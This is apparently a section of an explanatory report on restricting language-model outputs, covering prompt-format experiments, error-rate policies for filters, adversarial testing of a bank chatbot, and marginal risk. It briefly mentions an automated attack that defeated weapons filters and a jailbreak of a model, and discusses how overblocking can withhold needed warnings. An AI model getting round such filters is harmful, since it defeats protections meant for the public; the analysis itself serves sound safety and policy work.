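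In one task, the model had only three labels to choose from. It had to classify a borrower's risk as low, medium or high, using the borrower's finances and a clear set of rules. The correct answer was always medium, but how often the model gave it depended strongly on the wording of the question, and asking it to review its work didn't reliably help. When also asked for an explanation, the model sometimes began with "High risk", went through the figures and then corrected its answer to medium. In those cases, software that read only the first label would have recorded the wrong one, and limiting the reply to a label would have left no room for the correction.

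The other task was to name the best music album ever. When the model could write a list, *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* led the combined rankings, and *The Dark Side of the Moon* usually came third or fourth. When the team asked for one album without an explanation, *The Dark Side of the Moon* won by a wide margin, so asking for a shorter answer changed which album won.

The researchers then replaced the one-album format with a limit of 20 words. They did this with no other information, after the user had said "I love music", and after a remark that the band Tenacious D was underrated. The table gives the share of 50 answers that named *The Dark Side of the Moon*, with the number of different albums in brackets:

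| What came first | One album, temperature 0.8 | 20 words, temperature 0.8 | One album, temperature 2 | 20 words, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 percent (2) | 100 percent (1) | 82 percent (2) | 86 percent (7) |
| "I love music" | 100 percent (1) | 88 percent (3) | 100 percent (1) | 74 percent (6) |
| Tenacious D remark | 100 percent (1) | 80 percent (3) | 100 percent (1) | 80 percent (5) |

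At the lower temperature, the word limit concentrated the answers when no remark came before the question and spread them out after either remark. At the higher temperature with no remark, the limit slightly raised the most common album's share of the answers but also increased the number of different albums from two to seven.

The experiment tested one small model on a trivial question. The rise from 90 to 100 percent is a difference of only five answers and could be chance, but the fall from 100 to 74 percent is too large to be chance. The experiment also compared two restrictions, since the one-album format was in some ways tighter than the word limit. It therefore shows that a restriction's effect can depend on the rest of the conversation, but not that restrictions make models less predictable in general. A developer who adds a restriction has to retest the model in the contexts where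 people will use it.

When the user first said they disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, 50 answers at the higher temperature named seven different albums, and 300 answers named 11. The extra albums were rare, so the overall spread of the answers hardly changed. A tester can get a good estimate of a model's average behaviour long before seeing everything it might return, including its worst answers.

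### Restrictions as security measures with a stated error rate

Some researchers would ask how often a restricted model fails, and against whom, rather than whether it is safe. Glukhov and colleagues want developers to treat output control as a security problem, and to restrict the form of outputs where they need a guarantee. Amer and colleagues apply similar thinking to written policies. Because no filter can perfectly enforce some rules about meaning or effect, they recommend that policy writers replace "the system must never output this" with an error rate they will tolerate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary, and name who reviews the mistakes.

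A bank whose chatbot writes its own replies might set two limits. In ordinary use, no more than one reply in 10,000 may leave the subject of banking. In adversarial testing, no more than one in 20 skilled testers, each with a customer's account and 40 hours, may get the chatbot to announce that the bank has failed. To support the first limit with 95 percent confidence, the bank would need about 30,000 ordinary replies that all stay on the subject. To support the second with the same confidence, it would need 59 testers who all fail, or 2,360 hours of work. The first limit covers average behaviour and the second covers the worst case that a particular kind of attacker can reach, so meeting one doesn't show that the chatbot meets the other.

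A policy's weak point is its choice of adversary. A limit set in testers' hours would not have covered the automated attack that defeated Anthropic's weapons filters in 2026, which took hundreds of thousands of queries. A policy also needs different wording where a guarantee is possible. Amer and colleagues ask developers to distinguish what they have proved, what they have measured and what they only expect. A bank whose bot picks replies from a fixed list of sentences can prove that the bot won't return an unlisted one, and it needs an error rate only for how often the bot picks the wrong sentence.

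Stricter limits aren't always safer. Amer and colleagues warn that blocking an output can also cause harm, because the output may include a warning or a remedy that somebody needed. For example, a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar idea that would have revealed a weakness. A restriction can also block the objection that would have exposed its own faults. The researchers present these harms as possibilities and haven't found a filter that caused them. They argue that anyone who wants to block more in the name of safety has the burden of examining what the extra blocking might do.

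They also consider how demanding this duty is. If any permitted output might prove indispensable, a safe filter would have to let all of them through, which is impossible for some policies. But several outputs can often meet the same need, so it may be enough to let one of them through. On a help bot, "I'll connect you to a member of staff" can serve nearly every customer whose question isn't on the list. Without that reply, a customer who asks about a new scam may get no useful answer while money leaves their account.

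### What the answer depends on

Supporters and critics of restriction disagree mainly about whether the output alone defines the harm, whether the developer also restricts inputs, how much usefulness users can be asked to give up, and whether users can get the same output elsewhere. The answers differ for a bank's help bot, an assistant that writes news, and a general chatbot.

Most of the harm that the bank's help bot could do can be identified from its output alone. The bank mainly wants to prevent statements it hasn't approved, and software can check whether a sentence is on the approved list. Staff still have to consider when each sentence would mislead, but that is feasible for 700 sentences. A news assistant is nearly the opposite, because the harm of a report depends on whether it is true. A general chatbot can do both kinds of harm, depending on the subject.

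The benefit of restricting inputs depends on the application. If a bank's help bot has menu buttons instead of a text box, the bank can test every path through the conversation, provided that the replies don't vary. For a news assistant, input restrictions may be more useful than any check on the finished article. A newsroom could have the assistant write about bank failures only from documents that the software fetches directly from the regulator, so a user who wanted a false story would have to forge the source first. The model might still misreport a real document, and the newsroom couldn't use the assistant for failures that the regulator hasn't announced. Restricting a general chatbot's inputs this way would stop it from being general-purpose. AI Dungeon and Gap's chatbot also accepted free text, and their users exploited it.

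People ask a help bot a limited range of questions, so they lose little if it can answer only those. By Bank of America's figures, fewer than 2% of users fail to find what they need, and staff can help them. Other narrow products lose more. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that a file-finding assistant limited to fixed commands would lose most of the benefit of a language model. A news assistant that refused to report any bank failure would be useless to a financial newspaper, though it might still suit a sports site. Users of a general chatbot expect it to handle requests that nobody foresaw, so its developer can close off only narrow subjects.

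How much a restriction achieves depends mostly on the available substitutes. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. By that measure, restricting a bank's help bot prevents almost no fake news, because a forger can use an open-weight model instead. The restriction protects the bank from false statements under its own name. The same is true of a news assistant, unless it can publish directly to a newspaper's website. An article there would carry the newspaper's reputation, which no substitute offers, so the newspaper gains more from controlling who can publish than from restricting what the model can write.

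For a general chatbot, marginal risk depends on the subject and changes over time. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open-weight models added little risk when used to find software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk when used to make intimate images without consent. Two years later, the US government was concerned enough about models finding vulnerabilities that it cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak. The marginal risk of the bank story is close to zero because open-weight models can already write it.
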